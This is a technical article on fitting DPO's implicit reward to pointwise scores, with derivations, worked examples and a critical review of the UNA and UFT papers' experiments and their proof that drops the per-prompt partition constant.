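# Offline preference learning from pointwise rewards: fitting DPO's implicit reward to scores and single-response feedback

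## Scores, preference pairs and the implicit reward

Much of the training that makes a large language model useful after pretraining depends on people or programs judging its answers. A rater may compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or a single answer may be judged alone, with a mark out of five, a thumbs-up, or the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, learns from comparisons and treats the model itself as a kind of reward function. Researchers have since tried to extend this idea to answers that are scored individually. The obstacle is a constant in the reward that differs for each prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared but remains when a single answer's reward is fitted to its score.

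### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns each response y a probability π(y|x), the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on x and the tokens before it. Training usually starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Researchers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model π_ref, to compare with the policy.

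An explicit reward r(x,y) is a number that comes from outside the policy. A person can supply it, or an AI judge, or a test suite. Very often it comes from a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

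P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards does not change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together. Developers sample responses, collect comparisons, fit a reward model, and then adjust the policy so as to maximise, on average over prompts,

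E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard optimiser for this objective, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a lot of memory and computation. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts reward) and generates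 fresh responses at every gradient step.

### The optimal policy and its partition function

The objective has an exact solution, and the algebra takes little more than logarithms; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out every line of it. Start with one prompt. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they merge into a single average:

maximise E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

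Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Now write r/β as log exp(r/β) and move it into the denominator, which becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). That expression looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ),

or, in words, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt. Divide the denominator by Z(x), subtract log Z(x) to make up for it, and the problem reads

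minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x) ) ) ] − log Z(x).

The average is now a KL divergence between the policy and a proper distribution, and log Z(x) does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy for KL-regularized reward maximization multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. The factor rises more steeply when β is smaller, so a small β puts most of the probability on the highest-reward responses, while a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

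The same equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms of both sides, solve for the reward, and

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with the two models can compute without a reward model. The second term, β log Z(x), is the per-prompt constant, which is the same for every response to a given prompt but differs between prompts.

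Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.859, and the constant is log 1.859 = 0.620.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Explicit reward | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal probability | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Implicit reward | 0.380 | −0.620 |
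| Explicit minus implicit reward | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The optimal policy leaves some probability on the other response, because putting all of it on response A would raise the penalty by more than it would raise the expected reward. Its implicit rewards are 0.380 and −0.620, each 0.620 lower than the explicit rewards of 1 and 0, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

### How a comparison cancels the constant

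Subtract one response's reward from the other's and β log Z(x), which both contain, disappears:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ).

Bradley-Terry needs nothing except this difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, replaced the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, and asked for the policy that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable. With y₁ as the response that the rater preferred, the loss for one pair is

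−log σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

This is the DPO loss. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with the largest steps on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The method spread quickly, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

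Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), and this factor cancels. If the example's rewards were 4 and 3, Z would rise from 1.859 to 37.3 and the constant from 0.620 to 3.620, but the optimal policy would remain (0.731, 0.269). In each set of equivalent rewards, a policy's log-ratio can express only the one whose partition function is 1. In the example, that reward assigns 0.380 and −0.620 to the two responses. Using it does not limit the preferences DPO can model, because every reward in the set predicts the same preferences.

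### The constant in a single score

Suppose a dataset contains response A, with a reward of 1, but not response B. The implicit reward of A should equal 1 minus the constant, which depends on B's reward. If B would have scored 0, the constant is 0.620 and the target is 0.380, so training should make A more likely. If B would also have scored 1, the constant is 1 and the target is 0, so the policy should stay where it is. If B would have scored 2, the constant is 1.620 and the target is −0.620, so training should make A less likely. How the policy should change for the same recorded score therefore depends on how good the reference model's other answers are.

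Real prompts have more than two responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 distinct strings of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute Z(x) by summing over all of them. One alternative is to sample some responses from the reference model, score them and average exp(r/β). In the toy case, a few dozen samples put the constant within about 0.1, but sampling fails badly at the settings practitioners use. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculated that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes roughly 10^40 samples. At that β, a response whose reward is higher by 1 weighs about 22,000 times as much in the average, so the estimate depends on very rare, high-reward responses that any practical sample will miss. The 10^40 figure depends on the normal distribution's unbounded upper tail. Rewards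 with an upper limit need fewer samples, but sampling is still not a general solution. One line of work drops the constant, on the claim that the log-ratio alone is the optimal reward; other methods learn the constant, fix it in advance or arrange for it to cancel.

Scores from a reward model can add a further offset. Bradley-Terry training on comparisons does not penalise adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards, so the model's zero point can differ between prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that under a model trained this way, a response with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. Regression on human ratings does penalise such shifts. In principle the offset is harmless because a correct Z(x) absorbs it, but a method that guesses or ignores this constant keeps the full error.

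### What pointwise feedback looks like

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset of human ratings for 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the first round, agreement between annotators on helpfulness was 0.465, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.791 after clearer guidelines, extra annotators, reviews and filters, by which point Wang, Dong and colleagues had discarded about half of all annotations.

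*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to score 255,864 responses to 63,967 instructions, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses to an instruction in the same prompt, to keep the scoring consistent. The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because this gave better calibrated scores. Both datasets contain pointwise scores, but those scores are partly based on comparisons between responses.

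They also hold several responses per prompt, so one can still subtract scores to cancel the constant. User feedback rarely allows this, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chat reply is one bit about one response, and the same prompt may never appear again with a second response to compare.

Solutions to coding and mathematics problems can be scored without anyone judging them. For programming problems from the site LeetCode, Matrenok and colleagues used the share of test cases that a solution passes as its reward. Although such a score means the same thing on every problem, the per-prompt constant still matters because it reflects how hard the problem is for the reference model. With rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β at 1, the implicit reward of a correct solution should be 0.065 on a problem that the reference model solves nine times in ten and 0.841 on a problem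 that it solves one time in ten.

### What a pair discards

Turning scores into pairs loses the size of the difference, since a narrow win and a wide one produce the same label. In principle, Bradley-Terry can recover the gap from repeated votes. If responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, B should win 27% of the time, and that share implies a gap of 1. But preference datasets usually include each pair only once, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows past 1. Tied pairs may be dropped altogether. To train with DPO on HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues discarded every pair with equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs.

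A preference pair also doesn't record how good either response is in absolute terms. One response is preferred even when both are bad. Matrenok and colleagues object that when both are better than anything the policy currently writes, the loss can still push down a response worth learning from. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they let annotators mark neither response as valid. They then had to remove those annotations from the dataset because a pairwise loss cannot use them.

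### Which judgement is more reliable

These losses must be weighed against the common view that people compare responses more reliably than they score them. Raters differ in what they mean by a 3, and a five-point scale is coarse. HelpSteer2-Preference allows a rare direct check because the same responses have both kinds of label. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness scores. Agreement was 0.878 for the final preferences and 0.791 for the ratings. This comparison somewhat favours the preferences, because the final set excludes the 22% of samples whose average preference was close to zero, which are the ones where people disagree. Agreement was 0.843 before that exclusion, and only 0.489 for the raw preferences with strength included. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts who judged paintings both ways also agreed more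 in their pairwise judgements, on all four overall measures.

With AI judges, separate scores can be more reliable than direct comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers for which a judge model already had a favourite and rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. In direct comparison, the judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, the order flipped in only 9% of cases. Separate scoring may be steadier partly because it is coarse. On pairs built to be equally good, it correctly gave identical scores 85 to 93% of the time, but a scale that produces ties so often will also miss real differences of the kind that the HelpSteer2 annotators could see. Still, for a developer whose labels come from an AI judge, the result removes much of the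 reliability argument for pairs.

How well people can compare responses also depends on the task. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) acknowledges that comparisons can be easier to obtain than absolute scores, but finds them hard to make well for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, where raters who lack the expertise may judge by style instead. A test suite can score code without being influenced by style. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on matched data, the two formats performed almost equally well. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. A model trained first on ratings and then on preferences reached 94.1, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks.

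### Where responses come from, and AlpacaEval 2

Results in this field depend heavily on where the training responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed dataset from any source, such as people, a stronger model or a mixture. On-policy responses come from the current policy as it changes, while off-policy responses come from another model or an earlier version of the policy, very often the reference model. The terms overlap, since a stored file of the reference model's responses is both offline and off-policy. Usage also varies, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the on-policy and off-policy labels only to methods that gather new data during training. DPO can use any of these sources because the equation linking reward and optimal policy holds for every response. But a real training run includes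 only a small sample of responses, and because the equation describes the optimum, it doesn't guarantee how the trained policy will behave on the others.

The most common measure for chat models is AlpacaEval 2. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means the model is level with the baseline. The judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model's own win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was prompted to be concise or detailed. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty,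 then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, from 0.94 to 0.98.

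## Fitting the implicit reward to a score by squared error

The simplest way to train on single scores is to ignore the per-prompt constant and fit the implicit reward directly to the score. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *UNA* (unified alignment), which they have since revised and retitled, and justified it with a proof that the log-ratio alone is an optimal reward. Wang (2025), in *GIFT*, a follow-up by UNA's lead author, describes the step more plainly as dropping the log Z(x) term.

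### The loss and its gradient

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response and a score. The developer first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so that a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. The loss is the squared gap between this score and the response's implicit reward, r̂:

L = ( r(x,y) − r̂(x,y) )², where r̂(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The score and the reference probability are fixed numbers, so only log π(y|x) changes as the policy's weights change. The chain rule gives

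∇L = −2β ( r − r̂ ) ∇log π(y|x).

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which makes a response more likely when its score is above its implicit reward and less likely when its score is below.

Before the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the gradient is −2βr ∇log π(y|x). The gradient for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is −∇log π(y|x), so UNA starts out as imitation weighted by score. If a prompt has two responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, DPO would raise the first relative to the second, whereas UNA's first step pushes both up, with three times the weight on the first. Even a poor answer is imitated somewhat unless its score is exactly zero.

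Unlike imitation, UNA sets a target log-ratio for each response. With β at 0.03, the target for a score of 0.9 is 30. Over a 200-token response, that is 0.15 per token, or a rise of about 16% in the probability of a typical token. Above the target, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the response's probability. A smaller β allows a larger change for the same score.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the implicit reward explodes when the reference model gives a good response almost no probability. This overstates the danger at the start of training, when the policy gives the response the same probability and the ratio is 1. The more lasting effect is that the loss limits how far the response's probability can rise. If the reference model gives an excellent answer a log-probability of −500, the loss in the example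 above stops raising it at −470, and the policy will still practically never write that answer.

An early version of the UNA paper ran its experiments with a modified loss. Scores lie between 0 and 1 but a log-ratio can take any value, so Wang, Bi and colleagues passed the implicit reward through the logistic function σ before comparing it with the score:

L = ( r − σ(r̂) )².

They found this form more stable. At the first step the implicit reward is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, so training still raises the probability of a response with a score of 0.9, but now lowers it for a score of 0.3 and leaves it unchanged for a score of 0.5. The implicit reward that fits a score r exactly is log( r/(1 − r) ), which is about 2.2 for a score of 0.9 and infinite for a score of 1.

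The scaling of the scores therefore determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. The plain loss trains a response with a score of zero to keep its reference probability, and the logistic version does the same for a score of 0.5. Each rule amounts to using one guess at the missing constant for every prompt. For example, plain UNA gives a working solution to a programming problem a target of 1 whether the reference model usually or rarely solves the problem, although the correct target is much lower when it usually does.

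### Pairs and binary labels

In their survey of post-training methods, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues present UNA as filling a gap left by DPO, which needs pairs, and KTO, an earlier method that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels but cannot use finer scores. For binary labels, UNA treats a thumbs-up as a score of 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The loss can then be the squared error with the logistic function, or the cross-entropy that classifiers use.

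For pairs, UNA applies −log σ to the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is exactly the DPO loss. This makes the unification looser than the name suggests, because the pairwise version shares the log-ratio with the other versions but uses a different loss, with no explicit reward, squared error, or target for a single response. Since the pairwise version is the same as DPO, Wang, Bi and colleagues did not test it separately.

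### Online training in place of PPO

UNA also works with responses generated during training. The policy responds to a prompt, a reward model scores the response, and the policy is updated to reduce the squared error between the implicit reward and that score. UNA does not need PPO's value model, so it keeps three models in memory instead of four.

With responses drawn from the current policy, the plain loss follows the same gradient as RLHF. The gradient of the RLHF objective is

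E[ ( r − r̂ ) ∇log π(y|x) ] − β E[ ∇log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

The second term is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so any increases must balance the decreases. UNA's average update is therefore the first term multiplied by 2β. For the same reason, subtracting a per-prompt constant from r would not change the average update when training is on-policy, though leaving it out makes the updates noisier. In a fixed dataset, the responses do not follow the current policy's probabilities, so the extra term no longer averages to zero and leaving out the constant can change the average update.

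This equivalence holds only if the sampled responses are treated as fixed. Wang's *GIFT* also differentiates through the sampling, since a policy can reduce its average error by generating badly fitted responses less often. This adds −( r − r̂ )² ∇log π(y|x) to the update. GIFT standardises both kinds of reward within a group of responses to the same prompt, which changes the relative size of the two terms. In plain UNA with β = 0.03, the added term would dominate the first updates and favour low-scoring responses, so an implementation has to leave it out.

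The early version of the UNA paper compared online UNA with PPO on phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Wang, Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Model | Newer benchmarks, average | Older benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained phi-1.5 | 21.85 | 32.64 |
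| PPO | 16.78 | 38.12 |
| Online UNA | 21.71 | 50.00 |

These figures are weak evidence for UNA. The PPO model scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.73 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The untrained model had scored 22.76 on IFEval, so the PPO run appears to have collapsed. The untrained model's results also look wrong. It scored 24.08 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, which is about what guessing would produce. UNA reportedly raised this to 41.23, but training on chat prompts with a small reward model is unlikely to have taught the model so much. It seems more likely that the untrained model was evaluated incorrectly, in which case much of UNA's apparent gain on the older benchmarks is not real.

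UNA's speed advantage over PPO has also shrunk. The early version reported about 5.5 hours for UNA and 20 for PPO, for 100,000 steps on eight A100 processors. The revised paper reports about 6.5 and 8 hours, a saving of roughly a fifth. This is plausible because UNA drops one model but still has to generate every response.

### Offline results on Mistral 7B and Qwen

The revised paper's main experiments are offline. Wang, Bi and colleagues trained four base models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen, on HelpSteer2, and combined the dataset's ratings of each response into one weighted score. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, here of rank 32. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. The results for Mistral 7B were as follows:

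| Method | Feedback | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral 7B | none | 42.58 | – |
| DPO | pairs | 44.75 | 3.67 |
| KTO | binary | 47.72 | 4.46 |
| UNA | binary | 48.33 | 7.41 |
| UNA | scores | 55.09 | 8.78 |

The score version gained 12.5 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.2 for DPO. The binary version beat KTO on the same test by only 0.6 points, too small a lead to mean much with 817 questions. Its lead on AlpacaEval is larger but does not carry over to other models. On Qwen, the binary version trails DPO or KTO on most tests. The early version of the paper, which trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, also showed no clear winner on binary labels. UNA's best binary version averaged 30.02 on the newer benchmarks to KTO's 29.62, but KTO led on the older ones, 63.88 to 63.33. The evidence for UNA over earlier methods therefore comes mainly from the score version.

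The paper's best results come from runs that add HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series. Wang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not directly comparable with the others, because training on more data may by itself improve a model.

### How much the learning rate explains

The score version also used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, six times the 5×10⁻⁶ used for the methods it was compared with. A higher learning rate makes each weight update larger, so the score-trained model could move much further from the reference model on the same data.

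The early version of the paper makes a check possible because it includes the score version's results at several learning rates. These runs used Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback and the logistic form of the loss, with β = 0.03.

| Learning rate | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 25.74 | 44.03 | 40.64 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 27.68 | 45.45 | 44.05 |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 30.13 | 49.51 | 45.26 |
| 3×10⁻⁵ | 36.42 | 53.00 | 45.76 |
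| 1×10⁻⁴ | 40.78 | 54.54 | 42.91 |
| 3×10⁻⁴ | 41.29 | 53.08 | 26.73 |

At a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, which the other methods used, the score version lost its advantage. DPO reached 46.28 on TruthfulQA and 27.29 on IFEval, about the same as the score version, while KTO did better on both, with 52.26 and 29.42. Across eight values of β from 0.001 to 3, the score version's best TruthfulQA result at this rate was 45.52, still below KTO's best of 53.27.

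Wang, Bi and colleagues argue that scores need a higher learning rate because most scores lie between the binary targets of 0 and 1, which makes the errors smaller and the updates weaker. This has some merit, but Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, largely cancels the overall scale of the loss when it sets the size of each step. The score version also had more chances to do well, because the early paper tried 23 combinations of β and learning rate for it and only eight for KTO. The paper reports the best result for each method, chosen on the same benchmarks that it reports.

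None of this proves that DPO or KTO would have caught up at a higher learning rate. A squared error with a finite target corrects overshooting, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so UNA may tolerate large steps better. That would be a practical advantage, but showing it would require tuning every method over the same range of learning rates.

### The missing imitation baseline

The revised paper's main table also has no row for supervised fine-tuning. The Mistral 7B model in these experiments is a pretrained model that has not learned to follow instructions, so almost any training that makes good answers more likely should help it. With the plain loss, UNA does this from the first step, since it makes every response with a positive score more likely. DPO only widens the gap between two responses and can do that by making both less likely. UNA's lead over DPO could therefore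 come largely from imitating the responses, with the scores adding little.

*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead authors, offers a partial substitute. It fine-tuned the same Mistral model without scores on 20,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The model reached 51.06 on TruthfulQA and a length-controlled win rate of 8.07 on AlpacaEval. Imitation alone therefore gave about two thirds of the TruthfulQA gain that UNA showed with scores, and nearly the same AlpacaEval result. It also beat the DPO, KTO and binary UNA results in the HelpSteer2 experiment on both measures. The comparison is rough because the training data differ. A cleaner test would train on the same HelpSteer2 responses with their scores shuffled, so that any remaining gain could not come from the scores.

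### UFT: demonstrations in the same loss

UFT (unified fine-tuning) makes the link with imitation explicit. Developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations first and then train it on feedback, and the second stage can damage what the model learned in the first. UFT merges the two stages by giving every demonstration a score of 1 and mixing it with the scored responses. With the logistic form of the loss, a demonstration contributes

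L = ( σ(r̂) − 1 )².

No finite implicit reward brings this to zero, so the loss keeps raising the demonstration's probability, as supervised fine-tuning does. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the push weakens as r̂ grows. Its strength is proportional to 0.125 at the start and falls to about a tenth of that by the time r̂ reaches 2.

On demonstrations alone, UFT averaged 64.25 on the older benchmarks with Mistral 7B, compared with 63.17 for supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Bi and colleagues credit a KL term that keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. But the loss has no separate KL term, and at the β they used, 0.01, its push to raise a demonstration's log-ratio fades slowly, falling to a tenth of its starting value only at a log-ratio of 200. Here, too, part of the gap comes from the learning rate, which was 1×10⁻⁴ for their chosen fine-tuning run and 3×10⁻⁵ for UFT. At 3×10⁻⁵, supervised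 fine-tuning averaged 63.72, which halves UFT's lead. On AlpacaEval, supervised fine-tuning scored higher than UFT, 8.07 to 7.27.

The larger claim is about combining demonstrations with feedback. Wang, Bi and colleagues used 20,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 20,000 scored HelpSteer2 responses. They trained either on the demonstrations first and then the feedback, or on everything at once with UFT. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

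| Training | Mistral TruthfulQA | Mistral IFEval | Mistral AlpacaEval | Qwen TruthfulQA | Qwen IFEval | Qwen AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58 | 23.22 | 0.31 | 57.75 | 42.98 | 8.47 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.06 | 29.50 | 8.07 | 58.81 | 47.48 | 8.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 47.83 | 26.64 | 1.05 | 58.54 | 47.48 | 9.83 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 49.67 | 25.17 | 0.64 | 59.77 | 53.03 | 10.17 |
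| Fine-tuning, then UNA | 49.54 | 26.82 | 1.34 | 62.74 | 57.33 | 13.75 |
| UFT on both datasets | 54.05 | 46.03 | 8.28 | 66.70 | 64.05 | 13.79 |

On Mistral, all three two-stage methods, including UNA, did worse than fine-tuning alone. Wang, Bi and colleagues see this as the usual degradation from a second stage, but the drop in AlpacaEval from 8.07 to about 1 is suspiciously large. The average answer length also rose from 908 to between 4,945 and 6,215, close to the untrained model's 6,554. These models may have lost the ability to end an answer, which a mistake in formatting or training could cause. UFT looks better in comparison partly because they failed so badly. But it also scored 46.03 on IFEval, far above the 29.50 from fine-tuning alone, and that comparison doesn't involve the failed runs.

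The Qwen results are better evidence for training on scores, because the second stage started from a model that could already follow instructions and none of the methods collapsed. UNA beat DPO and KTO by nearly 3 points or more on all three tests. UFT added another 4.0 points on TruthfulQA and 6.7 on IFEval but almost nothing on AlpacaEval. However, UNA may have gained partly by imitating HelpSteer2's responses, which neither DPO nor fine-tuning on UltraChat alone would do.

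The balance between the two datasets also affects the outcome. With HelpSteer2 held at 20,000 examples, Wang, Bi and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations for Mistral from 16,000 to 260,000. TruthfulQA fell from 56.69 to 50.17, while IFEval and AlpacaEval fluctuated without a trend. Giving every demonstration a score of 1 assumes that each is as good as the best possible scored response. When demonstrations outnumber scored responses by 13 to 1, most training examples have the same score, and the loss carries less information about which answers are better.

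## Whether the log-ratio is the optimal reward

Wang, Bi and colleagues present UNA's lack of a per-prompt constant as a mathematical result. They start from the RLHF objective, derive a reward function equal to the log-ratio alone, and conclude that training can fit scores directly. Their algebra is correct until the last line, where they set a quantity to 1 even though the earlier lines already determine its value.

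### The proof line by line

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ).

DPO's derivation reaches the same expression and then divides by Z(x) to get a KL divergence. UNA's proof uses the log-sum inequality at this point. For two lists of positive numbers, a₁, a₂, … with total a and b₁, b₂, … with total b, the inequality states that

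Σ aᵢ log( aᵢ/bᵢ ) ≥ a log( a/b ),

and the two sides are equal only when aᵢ/bᵢ is the same for every i. It follows from Jensen's inequality, applied to the convex function z log z.

Here the aᵢ are the policy's probabilities, which total 1. The bᵢ are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β), and their total is Z(x). The sum in the objective is therefore at least log(1/Z(x)), so no policy can push the objective above β log Z(x). A policy reaches this maximum when the ratio is the same for every response. Wang, Bi and colleagues call the shared value 1/λ:

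π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) = 1/λ.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log λ.

They then take the special case λ = 1, in which the last term vanishes and only the log-ratio remains.

The log-sum inequality adds less than it seems to, because Rafailov and colleagues already use its special case for two lists that each total 1, which is that a KL divergence is never negative. Both proofs describe the same optimal policy and differ only in the choice of λ.

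### Why λ cannot be chosen

Multiplying out the equality condition and summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = Z(x)/λ, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. So λ must equal Z(x). In the two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0, λ is 1.859. Setting λ to 1 would give the responses values of 1.359 and 0.5, which don't sum to 1 and so can't be their probabilities.

λ is constant only within a prompt, though the paper calls it a constant. Z(x) depends on the rewards and the reference model's answers, so λ varies between prompts.

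Wang, Bi and colleagues derive this themselves in an appendix. They allow an extra term f(x) in the reward and use the fact that probabilities sum to one to obtain Z(x) = λ exp(f(x)/β). Taking logarithms gives f(x) + β log λ = β log Z(x), which is DPO's constant. They correctly conclude that the two reward functions agree. But setting f(x) and β log λ to zero then amounts to assuming that Z(x) is 1. They accurately describe this as the case where implicit and explicit rewards are exactly the same, but the scores and the reference model determine whether it holds, and a training method cannot impose it.

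One step in the appendix rules out the special case in which β log λ is zero. To keep the sum finite when there are infinitely many possible responses, Wang, Bi and colleagues require f(x) to be greater than the highest reward. Every factor exp((r − f)/β) is then below 1, so their average under the reference model, λ, is also below 1 and β log λ is negative. The requirement is unnecessary, since any upper limit on the rewards keeps the sum finite.

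### Scores that no policy can match

Implicit rewards have to satisfy a condition of their own. For any policy at all, optimal or not, exp(r̂/β) is just π/π_ref. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's responses gives the sum of the policy's probabilities, so

E[ exp( r̂(x,y)/β ) ] = 1, with y drawn from π_ref.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call such a reward self-normalised. In their analysis, a training loss that compares responses allows the learned reward to include any function of the prompt. If the loss instead fixes each response's log-ratio in absolute terms, the best learned reward is the explicit reward minus the per-prompt constant, expressed in units of β. This result agrees with DPO's equation and not with λ = 1.

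Self-normalisation also limits the average implicit reward. An exponential curve bends upwards, so if exp(r̂/β) averages 1, r̂ itself can average at most 0. The exact value is

E[ r̂(x,y) ] = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π ), with y drawn from π_ref,

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. In the two-response example, the optimal implicit rewards of 0.380 and −0.620 average −0.12.

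Scores between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition only if every response the reference model can write scores exactly 0. Otherwise exp(r/β), which is never below 1 for such scores, averages more than 1. The resulting constant, β log Z(x), can be large relative to the range of scores. If one in a hundred of the reference model's responses scores 0.9 and β is 0.03, Z(x) is at least 10¹¹ and the constant is at least 0.76.

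The logistic form of UNA's loss converts scores below 0.5 to negative targets, so the condition could hold, though it is unlikely to. A score of 0.9 becomes a target of 2.2. At the same β, the condition could hold only if the reference model wrote answers that good less than once in 10³¹ tries.

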